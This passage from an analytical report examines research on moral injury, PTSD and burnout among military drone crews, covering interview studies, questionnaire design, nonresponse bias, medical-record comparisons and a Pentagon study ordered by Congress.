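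They concluded that four things added to the crews' distress and moral injury: traumatic images on screen, unwelcome experiences of sharing (apparently talking about the work), poor psychological preparation and intense scrutiny. Lee's article helps explain the scrutiny. Crews know that their own operations room, a headquarters in Qatar and several intelligence agencies may be watching a strike live, and that the squadron will replay the video at its morning briefing. Only the traumatic images directly support the argument about the camera. Better training or less intrusive supervision might ease the other pressures without changing what crews see.

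The researchers submitted a paper to the *Journal of Traumatic Stress* in September 2020, but it appears never to have been published. The interviews seem to come from Lee's earlier work. CREST's *Understanding Moral Injury in Police Online Child Sex Crime Investigators* describes a project he led for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, a British research body. The team began by reanalysing ten of his earlier Reaper interviews, almost certainly the same ten, and used the results to frame questions for six police officers who investigate child abuse images. The report that Doyle, Lee and colleagues (2020) published under the same title concerns the police.

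The ten interviews therefore do not independently confirm Lee's findings. CREST does not explain how the team chose them. If the team picked interviews rich in moral conflict, the themes describe what such conflict is like but not how common it is. The team also made no comparison with infantry or the crews of ordinary aircraft.

The finding about poor preparation does agree with the summary of Lee's research in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. The summary states that the RAF gave Reaper operators no specific ethics training.

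### Who comes forward

Much of the best-known testimony comes from people who had a reason to speak. Bryant gave press interviews after leaving the Air Force. Tom was seeking treatment, and Norrholm and colleagues found both him and Jane, the accident investigator, through clinical research. As a counsellor, House was likely to hear from crew members in difficulty. People who slept well after a strike have little reason to see a clinician or call a journalist, and no one can estimate from these accounts how many such people there are.

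People can remember a strike vividly without feeling guilty about it. Scott Swanson fired the missile in the first intercontinental drone strike, in October 2001. Thirteen years later he wrote that the image of a body tossed in the air "remains burned into my memory", and that the strike felt nothing like a video game. He expresses no regret in the passage, which Enemark quotes.

The objection about treatment and publicity largely doesn't apply to Lee's interviews, because he worked inside the squadrons and gave his interviewees pseudonyms. He spoke to 45 serving and 21 former crew members, and to 24 spouses and partners. Crew members' reactions varied widely. "Ken" had enjoyed his time on the Reaper and missed the thrill of a successful strike, and his wife agreed that he seemed relatively unaffected. A very experienced crew member said their heart rate barely moved during a strike. Two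 others had independently reached a point where they could no longer kill, even when the target was lawful. Most fell in between. "Rory", a sensor operator, thought that anyone who claimed to be unaffected was lying, but he enjoyed the work and would change nothing about his five years in it.

Lee's sample has its own biases. Serving personnel may play down their distress to protect their careers, while people who want to unburden themselves may be keener to take part. Lee recalled in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that 25 respondents to his earlier questionnaire wrote a total of 40,000 words. He offers his cases as illustrations and does not claim that anyone in them has a confirmed moral injury.

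The interviews do rule out the claim that crews feel nothing. They also suggest that a conscience can be troubled and dulled at the same time. "Jake", a sensor operator, hated having killed people in a calculated way and hated that he seemed "to be able to live with it now".

### More watching, more guilt

If the camera creates a bond with the target, crews should feel more guilt the longer they watch and the sharper the picture is. Targeted killings should also cause more guilt than close air support.

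Blair and House complicate this prediction. They were surprised to find that the better their crews knew certain targets, the less the strikes troubled them. They explain this by distinguishing "tragic" enemies, who fight for understandable reasons, from "malicious" ones, such as Islamic State leaders who raped children and beheaded captives. With a tragic enemy, distress keeps rising as the crew gets to know the person. With a malicious enemy, it rises while the crew sees only a human being, then falls as the crew learns what that person has done. The greatest danger comes from what Blair and House call "just killing", when a crew has a clear picture of someone's life but no idea why that person has to die.

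Blair and House's theory can explain almost any result. If a crew feels fine after weeks of watching, the target must have been malicious, and if the crew feels terrible, the target must have been tragic. To test the theory, researchers would have to record what crews believed about a target before the strike and ask about guilt afterwards. Even then, a briefing on the target's crimes might reduce guilt by restoring some of the distance that the camera removed, since Grossman counted certainty that the enemy deserves punishment as a form of distance. The briefing also comes from the chain of command that wants the strike carried out, although Blair and House want crews to judge the case for themselves.

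If sharing the danger eases guilt, FPV pilots near the front should feel less of it than crews in Nevada. They should also feel less if the daily commute causes the harm, because they do not go home after each shift. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore could not show which explanation was right. If helplessness contributes to guilt, analysts who never release a weapon should also report it, and some crews should feel worse after holding their fire than after a strike. Researchers would have to ask about more than killing to detect either pattern.

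## How moral injury in remote crews is studied

No laboratory test detects moral injury and no diagnostic manual lists it as a disorder, so researchers identify it from what crew members tell them or a doctor. They mainly use confidential surveys, semi-structured interviews, clinical interviews and medical records.

Estimates of PTSD among drone operators can depend on how it is measured. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the early American research for a task force of psychologists. In surveys, 4 to 5 per cent of drone operators reported PTSD symptoms severe enough for a diagnosis, but medical records gave a rate of 1 per cent. Both figures could be accurate, because surveys count people who report symptoms, while medical records count people with a recorded diagnosis.

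### What each method can show

In a confidential survey, crew members fill in questionnaires and the researchers promise not to reveal who gave which answers. A survey can reach hundreds of people, including many who have never seen a therapist, so it offers the best chance of estimating how common a problem is. But some people who score above the cut-off turn out, on closer examination, to have a different problem, and some who score below it are ill. Confidentiality is also weaker than anonymity. A squadron's only female captain may suspect that her rank and sex are enough to identify her.

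Semi-structured interviews, like those Campo and Lee held, let crew members explain what a strike meant to them and bring out reactions that questionnaires leave out. Jake, the RAF sensor operator who hated being able to live with having killed people, was troubled by feeling too little, which questionnaires on distress mostly don't measure. Interviews cannot show how common such a reaction is, because the people who agree to talk may differ from those who don't. Answers may also depend on the interviewer, since an airman may give a lieutenant colonel a tidier account than he would give a stranger.

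Medical records cover the whole force, including people who ignore surveys, and let researchers follow the same person for years. But they don't show problems in people who never sought help. Jane, the accident investigator, thought nobody could get PTSD from watching videos, so she had little reason to ask a doctor about it. Records are even less useful for studying moral injury than for studying PTSD, because the American Z-code for moral problems is new and broad.

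In a clinical interview, a trained clinician goes through the symptoms of a disorder one by one, asks for examples, and judges how severe each symptom is and which event it stems from. The clinician can often distinguish nightmares about a strike from poor sleep caused by rotating shifts, which a questionnaire's total score can't do. These interviews take a lot of time, so studies that rely on them tend to be small, and many participants are already patients. A stronger design would interview a random sample of survey respondents, some with high scores and some with low ones, to learn how often the questionnaire is wrong. Researchers can do this for PTSD because they agree on what the clinician is looking for, but they have no such standard for moral injury.

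### The Moral Injury Events Scale

The most common questionnaire in research on soldiers and drone crews is the Moral Injury Events Scale, which Nash and colleagues published in 2013. It consists of nine statements, and respondents rate their agreement with each on a six-point scale. In paraphrase, the statements are:

- I saw people do things that were morally wrong.
- It troubles me that I saw them.
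- I broke my own moral code by something I did.
- It troubles me that I did it.
- I broke my own moral code by failing to act.
- It troubles me that I failed to act.
- I feel betrayed by leaders I used to trust.
- I feel betrayed by comrades I used to trust.
- I feel betrayed by people outside the military I used to trust.

The first, third and fifth statements describe events, and the second, fourth and sixth describe reactions to them. The last three mix the two, because respondents report feeling betrayed without having to name what caused the feeling. A Reaper pilot who feels betrayed by leaders may be thinking of a strike that should never have happened, or of a broken promise about leave.

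Suppose that Maria, an invented sensor operator, strongly agrees with three of the nine statements and strongly disagrees with the other six. With six points for each strong agreement and one for each strong disagreement, she scores 24. If she agreed that she saw wrongdoing, broke her own code and once failed to act, she has reported three events and said that none of them troubles her. If she agreed that she saw wrongdoing, that it troubles her and that her leaders betrayed her, she gets the same score but has reported distress. The score also doesn't show how long the distress has lasted or whether it has damaged her life.

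Researchers could avoid part of this problem by reporting separate scores for groups of statements, but they disagree about the groups. They identify them with factor analysis, a statistical method that detects which answers tend to rise and fall together. Nash and colleagues found two factors, which they called transgressions and betrayal. Bryan and colleagues found three, because in their military samples answers about one's own wrongs separated from answers about other people's. A 2020 analysis by Richardson also found two, but these were one's own transgressions and those of others, with no separate factor for betrayal.

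The disagreement matters for remote crews because they witness many acts they did not commit. An analyst who watched a beheading may strongly agree with the two statements on witnessing, and a sensor operator whose missile killed a child may strongly agree with the two on his own acts. If both strongly disagree with everything else, they get the same score for transgressions under the first model, although only one of them blames himself. Colon Rivera and colleagues analysed the answers of 375 Air Force drone personnel and found three factors, witnessing, self-related wrongs and betrayal, which supports the three-factor version for this population. They then used the three factors on essentially the same people, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed in a separate group of crew members.

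### Questionnaires that measure the injury

Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of measurement in moral injury care* that most studies of moral injury so far have measured exposure to morally injurious events. They regard this as a poor way to find people who need help, because most people who go through such an event never develop serious problems. In a survey of 1,232 American combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, nearly half reported at least one potentially morally injurious event, but only 6 per cent screened positive for probable moral injury. Treating exposure as injury would have made the rate almost eight times as high.

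That survey used the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. Respondents first state whether they did something wrong, failed to do something or witnessed a wrong, and describe the event in their own words. They then rate 18 possible reactions to that event over the past month, from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "extremely". The reactions include guilt, withdrawal from other people, helplessness and the thought that one should have been able to do more. Totals run from 0 to 72, and 27 or more indicates probable moral injury. Answers to the 18 items agree closely with one another, which suggests that they measure something in common, though not necessarily moral injury.

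Before analysing the scores, Griffin and colleagues read the descriptions and rejected 279 as too vague or as not describing a morally injurious event, such as one about unachieved personal goals. They sorted the remaining 645 people by their pattern of answers. About three-quarters had minimal symptoms, a fifth had moderate ones and 33 people had severe ones. All 33 scored above the cut-off, but three of them (9.1 per cent) had normal scores for both PTSD and depression. This is weak evidence about how often moral injury occurs alone, but it suggests that a study measuring only PTSD and depression can miss it.

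Secrecy causes two problems when the scale is used to study remote crews. A crew member who is not allowed to describe a classified strike could only write something vague, and researchers following the same procedure would probably discard it. One of the 18 reactions is not seeking support for fear that others would not understand. A sensor operator may keep quiet at home because the rules require it, and could then get a higher score because of an ordinary security restriction.

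The Moral Injury Outcome Scale also measures moral injury, using 14 statements about a person's state after the event. Some concern shame, such as blaming oneself or no longer feeling like a good person, and others concern broken trust, such as having lost faith in humanity. The separate scores for shame and broken trust roughly match the two definitions of moral injury, since Shay wrote about betrayal by leaders and Litz and colleagues added a person's own conduct. Researchers could use these scores to see whether a crew's trouble comes mainly from what it did or from the people who ordered it.

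This questionnaire overlaps with measures of PTSD. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a study of Ukrainians three years into Russia's full-scale invasion, in which the correlations between moral injury and PTSD severity ranged from 0.47 to 0.58. The two measures therefore share only about 22 to 34 per cent of their variation, so a score for one is a poor substitute for a score for the other. The respondents were not drone crews, and they reported more broken trust than shame, which may not be true of people who launch missiles.

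### Counting what crews see

Older combat questionnaires include questions about coming under fire, which hardly apply to a crew in Nevada. The Vicarious Combat Exposure Scale, which Prince developed in 2011, measures how often remote crews have encountered 16 kinds of event on screen. These fall into six groups: non-combatants, enemy forces, friendly forces, violent acts, the use of weapons and a sense of responsibility for what happened. Researchers can use the scale to compare an analyst who has seen many deaths with one who has seen few, even if neither has fired a weapon.

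Counts depend on memory, and a crew member who feels guilty may replay a strike repeatedly and so recall more deaths than a colleague who saw just as many. Frequency may also be the wrong measure, since one child's death can trouble a person more than fifty strikes on armed men. The last group also mixes events with reactions, because responsibility is partly the crew member's own judgement about an event.

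The scale can also produce circular results when researchers combine it with the Moral Injury Events Scale. Someone who has often seen civilians die will tend to agree with the statement "I saw people do things that were morally wrong", so part of any link between the two scores comes from respondents reporting the same event twice. This affects the Air Force's 2026 model of moral injury, which uses the events scale as its outcome. Pairing the exposure scale with one of the two newer questionnaires would give a clearer answer.

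### Why crew members stay silent

These questionnaires only work if crew members trust the researchers. Many worry that they could lose their jobs if they admit to a problem, as DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* notes. Pilots and sensor operators need medical clearance to fly, even from the ground, and a flight surgeon can suspend it. Analysts may fear for their security clearance. Worried crew members can ignore a survey, or fill it in and claim to be fine. False answers are harder for researchers to detect than missing ones, because they look the same as answers from healthy people.

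Some crew members may exaggerate their problems rather than hide them, for example if their squadron is overworked and they hope alarming results will bring more staff. Researchers can't assume that exaggeration and underreporting cancel out. Questions about guilt are probably more sensitive than questions about tiredness, because admitting guilt may sound like admitting that the strike was wrong.

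Teams from the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, where Colon Rivera also works, carried out several of the main early surveys. The Air Force can reach crews that no outside university could, and its researchers know the work and can hold security clearances. But respondents are describing their distress to the organisation that decides whether they fly. The Air Force also clears findings before releasing them, so outsiders cannot know whether it has withheld others. It has still published unwelcome results, including two early studies in which nearly half of the operators described themselves as highly stressed. Hijazi and colleagues took most of their figures from Air Force studies like these.

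Secrecy affects outside researchers as well. Hijazi and colleagues noted that many sources on drones are classified, and a military psychologist who advised them asked to remain anonymous. They also found that much of the writing came from organisations with a stake in defending or condemning drones.

### What silence can do to a rate

Suppose that the Air Force sends a survey to 1,000 crew members and 500 answer. Twenty of them, or 4 per cent, score above the cut-off for moral injury. Suppose also that everyone who answered was honest and that the questionnaire makes no mistakes. The true rate for all 1,000 still depends on the 500 who stayed silent:

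| Rate among the silent 500 | Injured among the silent | Injured among all 1,000 | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| 4% | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| 12% | 60 | 80 | 8% |
| 20% | 100 | 120 | 12% |
| 100% | 500 | 520 | 52% |

The true rate is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*, where *r* is the share of people who answer, *p* is the rate among them and *q* is the rate among those who don't answer. If half the crew don't answer and the measured rate is 4 per cent, the true rate is 2 per cent plus half of *q*, so it must lie between 2 and 52 per cent. A rate near the top of that range is very unlikely, but 8 per cent is plausible if injured people are three times as common among those who don't answer. The true rate could also be below 4 per cent if people with nothing to report are less likely to answer.

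Surveying more people does not reduce the uncertainty caused by those who do not reply. If the Air Force sent the questionnaire to 10,000 people and half ignored it, the range of possible true rates would be the same as in a smaller survey with the same results. A higher response rate narrows the range. If 900 out of 1,000 people replied and 4 per cent of them reported the problem, the true rate would have to lie between 3.6 and 13.6 per cent. Researchers can also check whether those who did not reply differ in age, job or length of service, compare the two groups' medical records without names, or try to interview a random sample of those who did not reply. Readers cannot work out the range if a survey report omits its response rate.

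### Small groups, single surveys and departures

Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If a survey of 375 crew members finds a rate of 4 per cent, that is 15 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.5 per cent even if the sample is perfectly random. The estimates become less precise when researchers divide the sample by job. Among 40 mission intelligence coordinators, one extra case raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a difference between coordinators and pilots could easily come from one or two people.

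Most surveys of crews are also done only once, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. If crew members who have seen more deaths feel more guilt, the deaths may have caused the guilt, or the guilt may have sharpened their memories of the deaths. Moral injury is by definition lasting, and a single survey cannot show whether a person's distress will last. Researchers would need to question the same people before their first strike, soon after it and again years later.

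A survey of serving crews misses those who have left, and Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people with the most morally injurious experiences may leave sooner. In a hypothetical unit of 100 people, 10 are morally injured. Over two years, five of those 10 leave, along with nine of the other 90, and 14 healthy newcomers take their places. A perfectly accurate survey would now find a rate of 5 per cent, though nobody has recovered. Interviewers can partly make up for this by including former crew members, as Lee did, but few surveys have tried to trace people after they leave.

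The last difficulty is choosing a group to compare drone crews with. In figures that Hijazi and colleagues collected, 2 per cent of airmen in non-combat jobs, 4 to 5 per cent of drone operators and 4 to 18 per cent of soldiers returning from combat reported symptoms at the level of PTSD. Drone crews therefore look unwell compared with the airmen but fairly healthy compared with the soldiers. Crews of ordinary combat aircraft are a closer match, since the Air Force has traditionally selected both kinds of pilot in much the same way, but Hijazi and colleagues found hardly any research comparing the emotional reactions of the two. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distance. Even drone and aircraft crews also differ in their hours, their danger, the time they spend watching a target and where they sleep, so a difference in guilt could come from any of these.

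### The study that Congress ordered

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to fill some of these gaps. The provision is section 737, according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*. It grew out of a proposal by Steven Horsford, a Nevada congressman whose district includes Creech Air Force Base, and he negotiated for it on behalf of the personnel there, according to his office's *Horsford Delivers for Military Families in National Defense Authorization Act*.

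The study covers troops and civilian Defense Department staff who operate drones in combat, analyse combat imagery or assess targets. The Pentagon has to estimate how common moral injury, PTSD and other conditions are among them. The anthropologist Georgia Butcher, who has studied drone personnel for years, told DefenseScoop that including analysts was "long overdue". She would also include communications staff, who watch the same video but take no part in the decision to strike.

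The Pentagon must compare these people with aircrew who have flown in combat and with a second group, which the final bill, as quoted by DefenseScoop, describes as "personnel in non-flying combat roles". That category would include infantry. This agrees with the August 2025 draft that Horsford (2025) offered in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. Other press accounts describe the second group differently. Task & Purpose refers to people in "non-combat roles", such as maintainers, and Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) has "non-combat flying roles". The difference matters because a comparison with infantry bears on whether distance protects crews, while a comparison with mechanics would mostly show whether combat work is harder than other work.

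The study must also examine several sources of stress: shift work and lost sleep, witnessing killing from afar, emotional disengagement and isolation, and exposure to civilian casualties or traumatic images. This could help researchers distinguish burnout from a troubled conscience. Emotional disengagement is also relevant to the fear that remote killing dulls the conscience. The Pentagon must also assess whether its mental health services suit drone personnel and recommend improvements. According to Army Times, Norrholm expects the results to guide policy and funding.

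Much depends on how the Pentagon, which is again studying its own personnel, carries out the order. Horsford's draft told it to consult the military's medical leadership, specialists at the Department of Veterans Affairs and scientific institutions, but did not specify a questionnaire or a minimum response rate. If the Pentagon chose the Moral Injury Events Scale, it could report exposure to potentially injurious events as if it were injury. The draft referred to members of the armed forces and civilian personnel who do this work, which would seem to leave out veterans such as Bryant and Yackley.

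The study is also unlikely to cover FPV pilots. Molly Campbell, a drone specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the American military has very little experience with FPV combat, so the research will look back at crews from the war on terror.

President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The Pentagon must send an unclassified report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 18 December 2026, a year after the signing.

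## How common harm is, and how much of it is job strain

Air Force psychologists who survey drone crews generally think most of the crews' distress comes from long hours, rotating shifts, too few staff and the clash between war work and family life, whereas other writers argue about distance and the camera. The psychologists also generally think most crew members are well. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 American pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force*. They concluded from the research so far that distress seems to come more directly from working conditions.

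The aircraft can stay over a target far longer than one crew can work, so squadrons fly it in shifts around the clock. In the survey, 39 per cent of respondents worked at least 51 hours a week, and 63 per cent changed shift every month or two. People whose working hours keep changing sleep badly, which makes them irritable, harms their concentration and leads them to withdraw from their families. When a squadron is short of staff, the remaining members work longer and some of them leave.

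Military health researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber listed further pressures in a 2013 report quoted in Time's *Drone Pilots*. These pressures include bases in bleak places, isolated work, long hours in front of a screen and no clear line between combat and family life.

The job-strain view has practical appeal because an air force can hire more sensor operators and change shifts less often, whereas nobody knows how to make killing easy on the conscience, or whether that would be a good thing. Air Force Special Operations Command took a similar approach when it asked RAND, an American research organisation, to identify problems in its drone workforce and recommend remedies. People who hold this view can accept that a strike may do lasting harm to a crew member, but they doubt that strikes explain most of the distress found in surveys.

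### Stress and burnout

Between 2009 and 2011 the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 people who operated the Predator, the Reaper or the Global Hawk. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, as did 41 per cent of sensor operators and 39 per cent of intelligence coordinators. The researchers linked the stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

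The best evidence for the job-strain view comes from crews of the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft that carries no weapons. Of its sensor operators, 48 per cent reported high stress, slightly more than any group on the armed aircraft. If killing were the main source of stress, crews who cannot fire should report less of it. But they may still see people die, so the comparison does not rule out harm from watching deaths.

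In two Air Force surveys that Hijazi and colleagues reviewed, most crew members blamed their distress on long hours, changing shifts, understaffing, fatigue, boredom, clumsy equipment, the location of their bases, worries about their careers and the difficulty of combining the job with a family. They did not rate killing civilians or constant images of death and destruction among the main causes.

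This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the most commonly named cause may not do the most lasting damage. A sensor operator whose shift changes every month may well rank those changes above a single strike, even if the strike still wakes him five years later.

The two sides also classify the daily switch between fighting and family duties differently. Chappelle and colleagues treat it as an operational factor, like shift work, while Enemark and Woolley treat it as a moral problem. A crew member who ticks "difficulty juggling work and family" may mean that he misses his daughter's football matches, or that he cannot bring himself to pick her up after watching a child die.

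Estimates of burnout vary with the definition. In a 2011 survey of 296 Predator and Reaper operators, summarised by Chappelle and colleagues, 14 to 26 per cent were highly exhausted and 7 to 17 per cent were highly cynical about their work. Operators counted as highly exhausted if they felt burned out, emotionally drained or used up at least one day a week. WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011), citing a Pentagon study, reported burnout in almost 30 per cent of drone pilots. Hijazi and colleagues report exhaustion in 20 per cent of drone operators and cynicism in 11 to 14 per cent, both higher than among airmen in non-combat jobs. They also report serious emotional distress in about 20 per cent of drone operators and 11 per cent of those airmen.

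Later accounts make some of these figures sound worse than they were. Norrholm and colleagues write that between 46 and 48 per cent of operators suffered psychological consequences that significantly affected their work or personal life. The Air Force's figures in that range were for people who reported high stress, and many people under high stress still do their jobs and get on with their families.

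In *Psychological and Spiritual Factors Affecting Well-Being Among Military Personnel*, Bufford, Frise and colleagues (2023) surveyed 354 Air Force personnel who worked with drones. They used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found a healthy group of 260 people and a distressed group of 94 (26.6 per cent). The distressed group had more symptoms of PTSD, more medical complaints, lower job satisfaction and less trust in the value of their own work. The strongest predictors of distress were a lack of meaning and the feeling of having too much work.

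Being in the distressed quarter is not a diagnosis, because the method groups people by how they differ from one another and not by a clinical cut-off. The group's make-up is also hard for every side to explain. Compared with the healthy group, it had a larger share of imagery analysts, who release no weapons, and of pilots on strike aircraft, who do, but a smaller share of sensor operators, who guide the missile and watch it land.

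### PTSD symptoms

Chappelle and colleagues designed their 2014 study to check a survey published in 2012, in which 5 per cent of 670 operators scored high enough on a PTSD checklist to be at high risk. Drone commanders wondered whether something unusual at the time had raised the figure, and Air Force leaders asked for a version of the survey that crews could complete online at work.

The checklist has 17 questions about the past month, each answered on a scale from 1, "not at all", to 5, "extremely". The team counted a person as meeting the symptom criteria if they had at least one intrusive symptom, such as nightmares, three symptoms of avoidance or numbness, and two of constant alertness, all of at least moderate severity. Of the 1,084 participants, 47 (4.3 per cent) met these criteria, with a margin of error from 3.3 to 5.7 per cent.

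The earlier survey counted people who scored 50 or more out of 85, and by that standard the rate fell by about two-thirds, from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent, or 17 people. The team had expected a result close to 5 per cent and seemed to have found one, but it had used a different standard. It suggested that the Air Force's decision to place psychologists with high security clearances in drone units may have helped. The mix of people who answered may also have differed, since 39 per cent of those invited took part in the earlier survey and 49 per cent in the later one.

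The symptoms fit the job-strain view fairly well. Among operators who did not meet the criteria, 32 per cent had at least moderate trouble sleeping, but under 7 per cent had repeated disturbing memories of a military experience. The team suspected that shift work explained much of the sleeplessness. But two-thirds of the 47 operators who did meet the criteria had such memories, which a bad work schedule would not cause.

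Operators who worked 51 hours or more a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less, and operators with more than two years in the unit were 2.6 times as likely as newer ones. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true ratio for long hours could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 5. Hours and time in the unit together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in who met the criteria.

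Even a precise result would not show whether job strain or killing caused the symptoms. An operator who works 55 hours a week instead of 40 sleeps less but also spends more time watching the war. The team counted surveillance hours as exposure to potentially traumatic events but did not ask what respondents had seen. A quarter of the respondents had also deployed to combat before they joined a drone unit, so some of the symptoms may date from earlier service on a helicopter or gunship.

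A later survey by the same group, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), partly addressed this problem by including only people who had witnessed at least one traumatic event live on screen. Of these 715 people, 6.2 per cent met the PTSD criteria. That is higher than 4.3 per cent, as expected if what crews see contributes to PTSD, but the margins of error overlap.

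### Medical records

Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013) describes a study by Otto and Webber that used health records to compare drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft on 12 mental health outcomes. It covered all 709 Air Force drone pilots who served between October 2003 and December 2011, and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The rate of new cases was 25 a year per thousand drone pilots, compared with about 16 per thousand other pilots.

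The raw rate was nearly 60 per cent higher among drone pilots. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, the difference in diagnoses was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that remote combat "does not increase the risk" beyond that of traditional combat. Since only about 58 drone pilots had any of the 12 outcomes, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

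Kieffer and Stahlman (2021) repeated the analysis with more people over more years. They followed Air Force members from October 2003 to June 2019, including 2,687 drone pilots, 6,793 other drone crew members (sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators) and 13,384 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed at least once. They found that drone pilots had fewer recorded mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs, while other drone crew members had about as many. Norrholm and colleagues note that these results conflict with other research.

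After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments, the rate was 56 per cent lower for drone pilots and 69 per cent lower for pilots of crewed aircraft than for people in other Air Force jobs, such as mechanics and clerks. The drone pilots' rate was therefore about 40 per cent higher than that of the other pilots. Otto and Webber's raw figures showed the same pattern.

The other crew members, including sensor operators, had about the same overall rate of diagnoses as other airmen. They had fewer diagnoses related to alcohol and drugs, but 32 per cent more PTSD.

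Pilots who fear losing their medical clearance have a strong reason to avoid a diagnosis, because even if they are treated and get a waiver, they often cannot fly for three months to a year. They also pass stricter health checks before they start. Either fact could make pilots' rates low even if the job itself does nothing to lower them.

Sleep disorders are the exception, and they lend some support to the job-strain view. Drone pilots had 32 per cent more of these on record than people in other Air Force jobs. Shift work would explain this, but so would guilt, since a pilot kept awake by a strike can tell a doctor about the insomnia without mentioning the strike.

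The Army's drone operators fare even better. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, studied the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.3 per cent of the operators and 6.9 per cent of the other soldiers. Operators were 34 per cent less likely to receive the diagnosis when age, aptitude scores, combat deployments and other factors were taken into account.

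Operators were also about a third less likely to take a PTSD screening test, and those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers. To explain the low rate, Nelson and colleagues suggest that operators may grow used to what they see, much as Alston feared, that the Army may select hardier people for the work, or that operators may hide symptoms to keep their jobs. Their data are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. The finding may not apply to Reaper crews, because most Army drones at the time were for reconnaissance, although the Gray Eagle carries missiles.

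### What the 8.2 per cent measures

Papers differ on what one figure from these studies, 8.2 per cent, measures. Norrholm and colleagues give it as the share of operators who received a mental health diagnosis within their first two years in the job. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, gives it as the PTSD rate that Nelson and colleagues found among Army operators within 24 months.

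The figure, from Otto and Webber, is the share of their 709 Air Force drone pilots who had at least one of the 12 outcomes for the first time in their careers during a period of just over eight years. The outcomes included PTSD, depression, anxiety, alcohol abuse and adjustment disorder, a short-lived reaction to a stressful change. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports the figure as a rate for any of the 12. Among pilots of crewed aircraft, the share was 6.0 per cent.

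The figure is therefore not a rate of PTSD, which fewer than 1 per cent of the drone pilots had on record, nor does it describe the first two years of service. It does not appear in the results of Nelson and colleagues' Army study, which give a PTSD rate of 3.3 per cent. Xue and colleagues also cite that study for the claim that strike crews suffer more burnout than surveillance crews, but Nelson and colleagues did not measure burnout or compare the two groups.

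### Why the results conflict

| Study | Who and when | What it counts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Any of 12 outcomes on record | 8.2% | 6.0% of other pilots; no significant difference in diagnoses after adjustment |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force drone operators, published 2014 | PTSD symptoms in the past month | 4.3% | None of its own |
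| Kieffer and Stahlman | 2,687 Air Force drone pilots and 6,793 other crew, 2003–2019 | New mental and behavioural problems on record | Pilots 56% lower; other crew about the same, with 32% more PTSD | Other Air Force jobs |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 enlisted Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | PTSD diagnoses | 3.3% | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |
| Bufford and colleagues | 354 Air Force drone personnel, published 2023 | Membership of a distressed group | 26.6% | None outside drone work |

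Much of the conflict arises because the two kinds of percentage measure different things. Chappelle and colleagues' questionnaire covers one month and includes people who never see a doctor, while the records cover every new diagnosis over several years. The percentages would therefore differ even if everyone were honest and saw a doctor.

Otto and Webber studied only pilots, who are officers with strict medical checks and a flying career to protect, whereas about half of Chappelle and colleagues' respondents were enlisted sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. Kieffer and Stahlman found raised PTSD in that enlisted group but not in pilots, so a study of pilots alone will tend to make drone work look safer than it is for the whole crew.

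The comparison groups differ too. Drone pilots fare better than the rest of the Air Force but somewhat worse than other pilots. Army operators fare better than other soldiers, a group that includes infantry. None of these comparisons supports the fear that remote crews suffer more PTSD than soldiers on the ground. The distance view would predict the Army result, although that view concerns guilt, which the Army did not measure.

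The evidence still supports the claim that most crew members are well. Even in Bufford and colleagues' sample, nearly three-quarters belonged to the healthy group. It is less certain that job strain causes most of the remaining distress. That claim rests on crews' reports of their own stress, on the Global Hawk comparison, and on links with working hours, which rise together with the hours spent watching people die.

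### Exhaustion, meaning and moral injury

None of these studies gives a rate of moral injury. The checklist that Chappelle and colleagues used has no question about guilt or shame. An operator who sleeps well but believes he is a murderer could answer "not at all" to all 17 questions. Burnout questionnaires don't cover guilt either. The medical records can't supply a rate, because they all predate the American code for moral problems.

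A high PTSD rate would not show that moral injury is common either, because some of the 47 operators with PTSD symptoms may have been ambushed on an earlier deployment and feel no guilt.

Bufford and colleagues come closest to the subject of moral injury. They found that distressed crew members scored low on "existential well-being", the part of a spiritual well-being questionnaire that measures a person's sense of purpose and satisfaction with life. They suggest that treatment may have to address guilt and shame as well as loss of meaning, but they did not use a questionnaire designed to measure moral injury.

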